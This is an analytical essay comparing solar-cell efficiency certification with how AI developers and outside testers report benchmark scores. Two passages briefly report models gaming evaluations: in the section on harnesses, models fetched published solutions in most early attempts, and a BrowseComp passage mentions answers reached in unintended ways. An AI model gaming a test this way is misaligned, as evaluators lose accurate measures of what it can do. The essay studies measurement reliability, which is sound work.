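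The argument about random errors is the weakest of these, because many errors in this field are not random. A missing mask, for example, can only add current, and Saliba and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers have little incentive to improve a calibration if it would lower their result. The certified cells are better evidence, although the papers did not always make clear whether both currents came from the same device. If the excess is real, the EQE check needs a correction for perovskites, and a group whose two currents always match exactly has probably made a mistake.

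### Mistake or deceit?

Critics of published efficiencies mostly did not accuse anyone of lying. Emery told Live Science that bad data need not be deliberate, because there are many ways to get a faulty reading from a very small cell. Saliba and colleagues blame a lack of common test procedures more than fraud.

Measuring a cell in several defensible ways and publishing the best result falls between a mistake and a fraud. An AI developer can similarly publish the highest score from several effort settings. Tian Qingyong, who runs the Chinese perovskite manufacturer GCL Optoelectronics, described the problem to the reporter Yin (2026) in *钙钛矿光伏领域首个国家标准发布* ("First national standard for perovskite photovoltaics published"). He said that companies used different areas and scan conditions, and that some did not let the cell settle, which left room for selective reporting.

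The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems (Fraunhofer ISE) has measured commercial solar modules more than 70,000 times since 2012. Its *Solar module output often overstated* reports that modules delivered more power on average than their makers promised until 2016, but that the trend has reversed since about 2017. By 2025 the median shortfall was 1.4%, according to TaiyangNews' *Fraunhofer ISE & PTB Report 0.15% Difference In PV Module Power Testing*. Measurement errors by Fraunhofer ISE are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because its results agreed to within 0.15% with those of Germany's national metrology institute (PTB) when both measured the same modules in December 2025.

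Random errors would not shift ratings across much of an industry from understating power to overstating it. Commercial pressure is a likely cause, since manufacturers sell modules by the watt. However, the modules the institute receives may not be typical, and a 1.4% overstatement is small enough for a manufacturer to blame on measurement uncertainty.

All these complaints concern figures that came from the makers themselves. They give no idea of how often a certificate is wrong, or forged.

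### Who checks the test centres?

A test centre's mistakes matter more than a manufacturer's because an error in its reference cell shifts the result of every cell the centre measures. Accreditation checks how a centre works, and round robins check its results.

To accredit a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, an outside body assesses whether the laboratory has competent staff, estimates its uncertainty properly and makes traceable measurements, meaning that an unbroken chain of calibrations links its instruments to national or international standards. Accreditation also has to be maintained. ACAP's *CSIRO's PVPL test lab leads international perovskite standards* describes a review at the photovoltaic laboratory of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. In July 2025, a senior researcher from Renewable Energy Systems in the United Arab Emirates examined the laboratory's procedures, particularly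 those for cells whose output drifts during a test.

Two laboratories can both have sound procedures and still get different answers. Dunbar, Duck and colleagues (2017), in *How reliable are efficiency measurements of perovskite solar cells?*, collected the results of earlier round robins on packaged silicon cells:

| Year | Participants | Cells | Spread in short-circuit current |
|---|---|---|---|
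| 1986 | Leading laboratories in 8 countries | 14 | 5.6% |
| 1989 | Leading laboratories in 9 countries | 5 | 1.54% |
| 1993 | 13 laboratories in 8 countries | 20 | 7.3%, or 1.9% after filtering |
| 2017 | Japan's AIST and 3 non-accredited laboratories | 4 | 0.8% |

This spread is two standard deviations, so about 95% of results should lie within that distance of the average. In 1986, results from even leading laboratories could therefore differ by more than many of the improvements researchers were trying to measure.

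The 1993 figures need some care because the organisers excluded three results that did not come from primary calibrations, then filtered the rest heavily to reduce the spread from 7.3% to 1.9%. Discarding outliers always improves agreement, even if the outliers are correct. But the organisers wanted to establish a common reference, the World Photovoltaic Scale, which is useful even if it is slightly off because all the laboratories that calibrate against it share the same error.

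Laboratories still disagree, even on silicon. *Study finds relatively good agreement in worldwide solar cell calibrations* (pv magazine, 2026) reports a comparison in which nine institutes, including three that run test centres for the efficiency tables, measured four silicon reference cells behind coloured filters. The measured short-circuit currents deviated by between −2.2% and +3.5%. Of 44 values, 37 agreed within the stated uncertainties. About 42 should have agreed if those uncertainties had the usual 95% coverage, so some laboratories probably understated theirs.

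The filters made this test harder than an ordinary measurement, and one of them shifted with temperature. Even so, the deviations are large compared with the relative difference of about 1% between LONGi's 27.8% and 28.1% cells. If two test centres each measured one of those cells, their results might not show which was better.

### Ten laboratories and three cells

Dunbar and colleagues also ran their own round robin, which gives the clearest picture of what accreditation can and can't achieve. Between April and October 2016, they sent the same three cells to two accredited laboratories, CSIRO's and NREL's, and to eight Australian research laboratories. One cell was silicon and two were perovskite. One of the perovskite cells responded much more slowly than the other to changes in light and voltage.

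The participants did not know how the perovskite cells were built or how they would behave. Dunbar and colleagues asked them for a "best practice" measurement, which had to include a voltage scan in each direction. CSIRO remeasured the cells at intervals to see whether they were deteriorating.

| Cell | Spread among research laboratories | Spread among CSIRO's repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 3.7–3.8% | under 1% |
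| Fast perovskite | 4.5–4.9% | 3.2–3.3% |
| Slow perovskite | 34.8–37.0% | 1.3–6.4% |

These figures are one standard deviation in efficiency, whereas those for the older round robins are two standard deviations in current. For comparison, the research laboratories' spread in current on the silicon cell was 4.8%. A 35% spread in efficiency means that if the average result were 10%, about a third of laboratories would typically report less than 6.5% or more than 13.5%.

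The mistakes in the silicon measurements were easy to identify. Only one of the eight research laboratories controlled the cell's temperature, and three connected the cell with two wires instead of four. With two wires, the voltage is measured through the same leads that carry the current. If 0.1 amperes flow through leads with a resistance of 0.5 ohms, the reading is 0.05 volts too low, or roughly a tenth of what a silicon cell delivers at its best operating point. Measuring the voltage through a second pair of wires, which carries almost no current, avoids this error. One laboratory's two-wire result was so low that Dunbar and colleagues left it out of the spread for silicon.

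Both mistakes lowered the measured efficiency, although Emery had said that most mistakes raise it. The difference may arise because a researcher hoping for a record will look for a loose wire after a poor result but may not look for a missing mask after an excellent one. The round-robin participants had no stake in the cells, so they had less reason to look for mistakes that lowered the result.

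The slow perovskite cell was hard to measure for a different reason. A silicon cell's current settles in less than a millisecond after the voltage changes, but in a perovskite cell, charged atoms drift through the crystal and affect the current for seconds, minutes or even hours. The research laboratories held each voltage for only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so their readings depended on the conditions the cell had been in before.

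CSIRO then repeated the laboratories' methods on the slow cell, using one operator and one set of instruments, to separate the effect of the method from that of the equipment. The results still differed by more than 100% and followed the same pattern as the original ones. Dunbar and colleagues estimated that a temperature error would need to be hundreds of degrees to cause a difference that large.

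The highest result came from holding the cell in the light for ten minutes with no current flowing, then scanning it quickly. Holding it this way temporarily puts the cell in a favourable state. The scans in the two directions also agreed more closely than under any other method except the most reliable one. A researcher who took that agreement as a sign of quality would have trusted a badly inflated figure.

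The most reliable method was to hold each voltage until the current changed by less than 0.2% per minute. Scanning in both directions this way took more than three hours in total, and the two scans agreed to within 1% near the point of maximum power. NREL already used a method of this kind, and its system automatically labelled ordinary scans of perovskite cells "bogus". CSIRO did not use this method in the round robin itself. Its slower scans, at 30 seconds per voltage, were still too fast for this cell and gave clearly different results in the two directions, although their average was close to the right value.

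Accreditation alone did not produce a correct measurement. Certification worked best where the device was stable and experts agreed on how to measure it, which is why an outside laboratory can correct a maker's mistakes on silicon. On the slow perovskite cell, an outsider who used a fast scan would only have replaced one wrong figure with another. If the same holds for AI, independent testing will correct little until testers agree on the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts, because those choices can change a score just as the choice of scan changed the measured efficiency.

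Dunbar and colleagues deliberately chose a slow cell, and many newer perovskite cells respond faster, so their figure of 35% to 37% is not a typical error for the field. They also tested a fast perovskite cell, and its spread was only 1.3 times that of silicon.

### Is there now a standard method for perovskites?

Test centres have since come closer to agreement. *Worldwide Round-Robin Inter-Comparison of Maximum Power Measurement for a Perovskite Solar Cell* (Tobe, Aoki and colleagues, 2022) describes the first worldwide perovskite round robin, in which six laboratories got results from 1.3% below to 7.5% above the weighted average. This time the differences came from the cell's condition rather than the measurement method. The cell had deteriorated, and it had spent different lengths of time in the dark between measurements, partly because of shipping.

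For their next attempt, the organisers used a hub-and-spoke arrangement to limit the damage to the cells. Seven laboratories took part, including NREL, Fraunhofer and AIST. Tobe, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Second Worldwide Roud Robin Test of Maximum Power Measurement*, called the results "remarkably consistent" but gave no figure for the spread.

Ordinary laboratories still disagree widely. *Round-Robin Interlaboratory Comparison of Large-Area Organic Thin-Film and Perovskite Solar Cells* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported relative deviations in efficiency of up to 111% among 20 laboratories. That is an extreme value, not a standard deviation, so it doesn't show that disagreement has grown since Dunbar's round robin. Chen and colleagues traced the disagreement to lamp brightness, EQE measurements, temperature control and the scanning method.

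A standard has been slow to arrive. In 2019 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main measurement standards for solar cells, issued a technical report on why organic, dye-based and perovskite cells are hard to measure. In *Standardising current-voltage measurements for metastable solar cells*, Fell (2020) wrote that the greatest obstacle was the lack of an effective procedure for stabilising a perovskite cell before the test.

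CSIRO researchers are leading work on an international document to fill the gap, IEC TS 60904-1-4. According to the IEC project record, the draft passed to its final stage in November 2025, with the next step scheduled for June 2026. In February 2026, ACAP said it was not yet finalised. *PNW TS 82-2518 ED1*, a proposal open for comment through BSI, Britain's standards body, would add a specification for small research cells. Its justification is that many efficiencies in journals and news articles are inaccurate and that laboratories are inconsistent with one another.

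China has moved faster, publishing its first national standard for measuring perovskite cells and modules in September 2026, to take effect in 2027. According to China National Radio's *市场监管总局发布首个钙钛矿光伏领域国家标准* (2026) ("Market regulator publishes first national standard for perovskite photovoltaics"), it requires laboratories to stabilise the cell before the test and sets common definitions of total and aperture area. Laboratories may use a fast scan for routine work, or slower methods that come closer to real operating conditions. One of the slower methods, which fits a curve to ten nearly stable points, is used to arbitrate when results conflict.

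Fell, of CSIRO, told ACAP that there "really can't be a product" without the international document, because companies need it to perform the mandatory stress tests. Manufacturers have not waited for it. GCL Optoelectronics, which helped draft the Chinese standard, told Yin that it had already completed a production line with a capacity on the order of a gigawatt a year.

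## How far do developers' own scores differ from outside measurements?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, checked developers' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, by running the benchmark itself on eight models released between 2023 and 2025. It found no significant difference between the published score and its own for any of them.

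### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

For each developer, Epoch took the best-performing model that it had also tested itself:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
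| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch counted a difference as significant if it exceeded about two standard errors. None of them exceeds one.

The last line doesn't belong in the comparison because Mistral had not published a GPQA result for that model. Epoch instead used a figure from another outside tester, which the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that came from developers, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be above it about 6% of the time. This weakly suggests that developers slightly overstate their scores.

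Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a developer could have overstated its score by 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, and still passed the test. These errors are larger than the comparison requires because they include variation from the choice of questions, which largely cancels when Epoch and the developer use the same 198 questions. The remaining error comes from randomness in the model's answers, which Epoch reduces in its own scores by running most models 16 times. A test based on this smaller error could have detected smaller gaps, but Epoch would have needed to know how many runs each developer's score was based on.

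The result also depends on which published score goes into the table. Epoch used a published score of 74.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, but Anthropic's system card (the long technical document that accompanies a release) for the later Claude Opus 4.5 lists 81.0% for Opus 4.1. The higher score is 7.8 points, or 2.4 standard errors, above Epoch's own result, and using it would have produced the only significant gap in the table. The 74.9% score and Epoch's own result probably both came from the model without extended thinking, a mode in which it works through a problem at length before answering.

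Epoch AI had earlier found one clear gap, for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch got 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which, because developers often don't report their prompt or their temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The eight-model comparison left this case out because it included only one model per developer.

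An outside score can be wrong too. In Epoch AI's tests, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it kept giving its answers in the wrong format. Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes running open models through several hosting companies. Some returned empty or cut-off answers, and in one case the effort setting never reached the model. Faults like these usually lower a score, so they may explain part of the 1.1-point difference.

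Testers find such faults partly by trying to reproduce known scores. This is sensible, but it makes agreement with the developer less independent than it looks, because a tester who has matched the developer's score has little reason to look for mistakes.

When Epoch varied the prompt and the temperature for one open model on GPQA Diamond, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be chance on a test of 198 questions. A multiple-choice test leaves the tester little else to vary. GPQA Diamond is like the silicon cell in Dunbar and colleagues' round robin, for which different laboratories mostly got similar results. Benchmarks for agents leave the tester far more choices.

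### One benchmark, several sets of conditions

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that human engineers have checked are solvable. The model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. It was one of the most widely quoted coding benchmarks until OpenAI, which had developed this version, stopped using it, but developers did not all run it in the same way:

| Model | Tasks | Runs averaged | Other conditions |
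|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | not known | tools for running commands and editing files |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | 4 | |
| Gemini 3 | apparently 500 | 10 | tools for commands, files and submitting an answer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | extended thinking off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | thinking on, maximum effort |

The companies left out the tasks they could not run. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* reports that 489 tasks were compatible with Anthropic's infrastructure, and Epoch gives a similar reason for OpenAI's 477. *SWE-bench*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, notes that Anthropic went back to averaging five runs for that model.

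Leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks could change a model's score. A model that solves 80% of the remaining 477 has solved about 382. Its score on the full set would be 76% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 81% if it solved them all. There is no evidence that the missing tasks were unusually hard for the models, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Averaging more runs makes a score more reliable but doesn't push it up or down. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which ten runs of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, with a standard deviation of at least 1.5. Averaging five runs reduces a standard deviation of 1.5 to 0.7 points, and averaging 25 reduces it to 0.3. A score from a single run is therefore much weaker evidence than either of Anthropic's scores.

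Anthropic's system cards also report the effects of two of the other changes, each of which moved the score by less than a percentage point. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% with extended thinking off and 80.6% with it on. For Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt urging the model to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times" raised the score from 80.8% to 81.4%, but Anthropic put the lower figure in its summary table.

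Other conditions had much larger effects on scores in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.1% at low effort, 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. While testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that tight limits on the test machines made up to 13% of results unreliable, mainly because programs ran out of memory. Doubling the limits cut such errors to below 1%.

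The harness also affected the scores. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench in two harnesses. It scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, which Anthropic used for its own model, and 64.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore led by 7.9 points when both models used Terminus-2, but by only 0.7 points when OpenAI's model used Codex CLI. Anthropic's summary table used the 64.7% score.

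### How much does the harness matter?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026) that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, a range of 4.9 points, in the standard harness on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 45.9% to 55.4% when run in Anthropic's Claude Code instead. Anthropic's own figure for the model was 52.0%, though not necessarily on the same selection of tasks. Zhang and colleagues also cite a score of 58.6% for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified in an open-source harness, compared with 72% to 75% in the harness of its developer, xAI.

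Most of these figures come from leaderboards and company reports, so the harness may not be the only thing that changed. A developer's setup can also use more computation, or make several attempts and pick the best. Few of these comparisons include the simplest control, running the same harness again.

Liu and Han included that control. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated at least some of the runs for every model. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model a single tool, a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long built-in instructions, separate tools for files and automatic shortening of the history when it grows too long. The models had no internet access, because in early trials the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published solution in 71% of attempts. These are the scores of the four models that took the larger of the two SWE-bench Verified sets,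 which leaves out the hardest 45 tasks (two figures in a cell are two identical runs):

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

In eight of the twelve possible comparisons, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode. Its answers sometimes reached the length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue. But no harness was best for every model. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent across two runs of each.

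*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a second experiment, which tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The model and harness shares look small because the result of a single attempt depends largely on the task and on luck. For a model that solves about half the tasks, they correspond to a typical difference from the average score of about 8 percentage points due to the model and 3 due to the harness.

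Zhang and colleagues had said that an experiment like this would refute their claim if scores varied more between models than between harnesses. These results count against the claim, but not decisively, because it covered only models of similar strength, and the three open models may differ from one another more than the leading companies' best models do.

Small experiments can easily exaggerate the effect of changing the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a different harness changed GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 27 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks, and another model's score changed by 13 points when it was rerun under the same conditions. A badly connected harness can have an even larger effect. Liu and Han mention one that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and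 73.4% with a complete one.

Developers may gain a little from using their own harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) estimates that developers' scores exceed the best open-source results by 2% to 4%, and attributes the difference to the harness and related choices. That estimate is rough, partly because the survey treats Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 as one model.

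A well-made harness thus usually changes a coding score by no more than 5 points, but occasionally by 8 to 14. These differences are smaller than Zhang and colleagues suggested, but still large enough to reverse many rankings in launch tables. Evidence is more limited outside software engineering. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that the harness had a relatively modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work but a substantial effect on how long it took.

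### The o3 gap on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester was much larger than any of the gaps on GPQA Diamond. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch. In April 2025, after OpenAI released the model, Epoch tested it and got about 10%.

Epoch suggested OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different selection of problems, since Epoch's test used a newer version of the benchmark. The model had also changed, and OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for practical use and speed. Most people remembered the 25%, but OpenAI's December chart also had a lower figure, close to what Epoch later measured.

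So both scores could be accurate, because they described different systems under different conditions. The Batch raised a similar difficulty with Claude Fable 5. Outside testers encounter the model's safeguards, but the developer can switch them off. This would be like a solar company announcing the efficiency of one cell and then sending another to the test centre. The test centre avoids this problem by certifying the particular cell it measured.

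### Comparisons of 2026 models

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) matched 194 scores reported by developers with outside scores for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR, the research fellowship programme behind the project, gives a 95% range of 3.5 to 6.6 points for this gap and reports no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

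The average gap of 5.0 points is much larger than the 1.1 points in Epoch's table, but it covers many more benchmarks and is less carefully controlled. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases. The page also reports that an audit of the method found 27 problems, including a bias toward reasoning models when choosing which version of a model to compare. It describes two scores 0.2 points apart as typical of the average gap, which can't be right if the average is 5.0 points.

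Even if the 5.0-point gap is correct, part of it comes from differences in testing rather than exaggeration. An outside tester such as Artificial Analysis uses one standard setup for every model, whereas a developer can choose the settings that suit its own model.

Some careful outside tests of 2026 models have come close to the developer's figure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring. CAISI (2026) measured 91% on GPQA Diamond, compared with Anthropic's 91.3%, and 79% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with Anthropic's 80.8%. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and limit on how much text a model may process.

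The main subject of that evaluation was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond but still came to a less favourable view of the model. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. On CAISI's wider set of benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's results show where the difference came from:

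| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 1 point on the science questions and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not made public. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. DeepSeek was free to choose which results to report, so the overall impression could be too favourable even if every score it reported was accurate.

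### Which scores get published, and by whom

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. The most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16%.

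GPQA Diamond ranked second, so Epoch's reassuring result comes from one of the few benchmarks that most developers report, and one of the easiest for an outsider to run. It is weak evidence about a benchmark that only one company uses, particularly if that company also wrote the benchmark and built the harness. Baack and colleagues found that announcements increasingly featured agent benchmarks over the year, so the scores developers highlight are becoming harder to check.

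Outside checks of a leading model's scores usually come weeks to months after its release, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). There are exceptions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, included outside results from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm Vals AI and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Developers also sometimes lower their own scores. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic cut a score on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp from 74.7% to 74.0% after a better check found nine answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

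*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count of who reports benchmark scores, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and that party was usually not the developer. The share reported by the developer alone was 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. These shares probably understate how much readers depend on developers when a major model is released, because the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards, which cover thousands of little-known models.

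Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had reported a result on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. They used the same threshold for benchmarks of every size, so some of those differences are no larger than chance would produce on a benchmark of a couple of hundred questions.

Readers usually can't tell why scores differ, because 96.5% of all the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the sampling temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Reuel and colleagues compared developers' and outsiders' reports for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers gave none.

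## Who measures AI models independently, and how independent are they?

No laboratory certifies AI benchmark scores in general, the way a test centre certifies whatever solar cells companies send it, but several organisations do part of the job. The ARC Prize Foundation certifies scores on its own puzzles, while Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis run a range of benchmarks on most leading models. METR, a US nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that models can complete and reviews developers' safety claims. Two government bodies, CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in Britain, test models partly for dangerous abilities such as hacking. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes reviewed results for MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, not how capable the models are.

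| Body | Chooses the test | Runs the test | Access to the model | Who pays | Who can hold back a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Foundation | The foundation | The foundation | Before or after release | Donors, including AI companies | The foundation, within a deadline |
| Epoch AI | Epoch | Epoch | Mostly after release | Grants, donations, some commissioned work | Epoch |
| Artificial Analysis | The firm | The firm | Before or after release | Business customers | The firm, at least after release |
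| METR | METR | METR | Before or after release | Mainly donors | The developer, under some agreements |
| CAISI (US) | CAISI | CAISI | Before or after release | Government | CAISI; developers' rights unclear |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | The institute | The institute | Before or after release | Government | The institute; developers' rights unclear |
| MLCommons | Its members | The company that enters the hardware | Not applicable | Member companies | The company, by withdrawing its entry |

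### Certified scores on hidden puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation's scheme is the closest to solar certification. The foundation introduced it in November 2025 because, according to its *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, developers and other testers used different tasks and prompts, so their scores weren't comparable. A score counts as verified only if the foundation has run the model on tasks it keeps from the public. The developer can then display a badge next to the score.

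Under the rules in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation picks the models and publishes the settings it uses. On ARC-AGI-3, it may report two results for the same model, one from a minimal harness shared by everyone and one from a harness that uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations. It labels the two results separately, much as the solar efficiency tables separate total-area and designated-area results.

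When a model runs on its developer's servers, the foundation has to send the hidden tasks there. It makes developers agree not to keep the tasks, but it accepts that some may leak over time and therefore calls the set "semi-private". It also bases each verified score on a single run, on which it spends at most $10,000, so the score depends partly on chance.

Small developers have a harder route because a commercial model qualifies for the main leaderboard only if its provider earns more than $10 million a month. Others can publish their complete system as open source. If the foundation selects a system, it compares the scores on the public and hidden tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard, the scores must agree to within 3 points. On ARC-AGI-3 the tolerance is 15 points, so the check would detect only a large discrepancy.

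The foundation promises to publish a score within 30 days of a model's release, so a developer could have an unreleased model tested, shelve it if the score is disappointing, and keep the score from ever being published. The solar tables have a similar gap, since nobody has to submit a certificate for a cell that fell short.

Five AI companies became sponsors when the scheme began, and their money went towards building ARC-AGI-3, so the foundation tests its own donors' products. Its policy bars sponsors from seeing hidden tasks early or delaying results, and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from taking part in decisions about it. An academic panel provides some outside control. At the launch, the foundation said the panel would "audit and validate" its methods, but under the current policy the panel does a high-level review that doesn't cover individual results. By contrast,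 an assessor who accredits a solar laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 examines how the laboratory works in practice.

MLPerf instead relies on competitors to check each other's results. Companies run the tests on their own hardware and submit the results with their code. Before MLCommons publishes the results, the other companies in the round can inspect the submissions and object. They have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and they know which shortcuts are tempting. A company that advertises an MLPerf result that hasn't gone through this process has to label it as unverified.

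This works for speed because an illegitimate shortcut is usually visible in the code. But training data can inflate a capability score, and no AI company would show its training data to rivals.

### Early access and who approves the report

A tester who waits until a model is on sale needs nobody's permission to publish. Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run itself, so it has none for models that companies use only internally. For most of its runs, anyone can read the model's answers and see how Epoch graded them. Artificial Analysis doesn't charge for a place in its public rankings. But it sells research to businesses and private testing to AI companies, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the firms it ranks.

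METR also tests public models, as in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The terms of its work with developers have varied a lot between engagements. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. In return, METR got both the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), along with the raw text of the model's reasoning, which developers often hide from customers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its own harness.

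Anthropic had the right to veto METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

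METR deserves credit for printing these terms at the top of its reports, which lets readers decide how much to trust a report that a company had to approve. But the disclosure appears only on published reports, so readers can't tell how often a company has blocked one.

Government institutes also depend on the companies' goodwill. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without permission because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. To test an unreleased model, an institute needs the developer's help. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British institutes, METR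 and others had received early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates.

### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

The best-known conflict of interest in AI testing involves Epoch AI, whose results are otherwise among the most open. Epoch presented FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems. Its paper on the benchmark did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until a revised version, which came out after OpenAI announced o3's score on 20 December.

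In January 2025, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and had the statements and solutions for most of them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied publicly that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

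There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. The promise was still weak protection, both because it was verbal and because a developer that holds the questions and answers can raise its score without training on them. It can use them to choose between versions of a model or to tune a harness.

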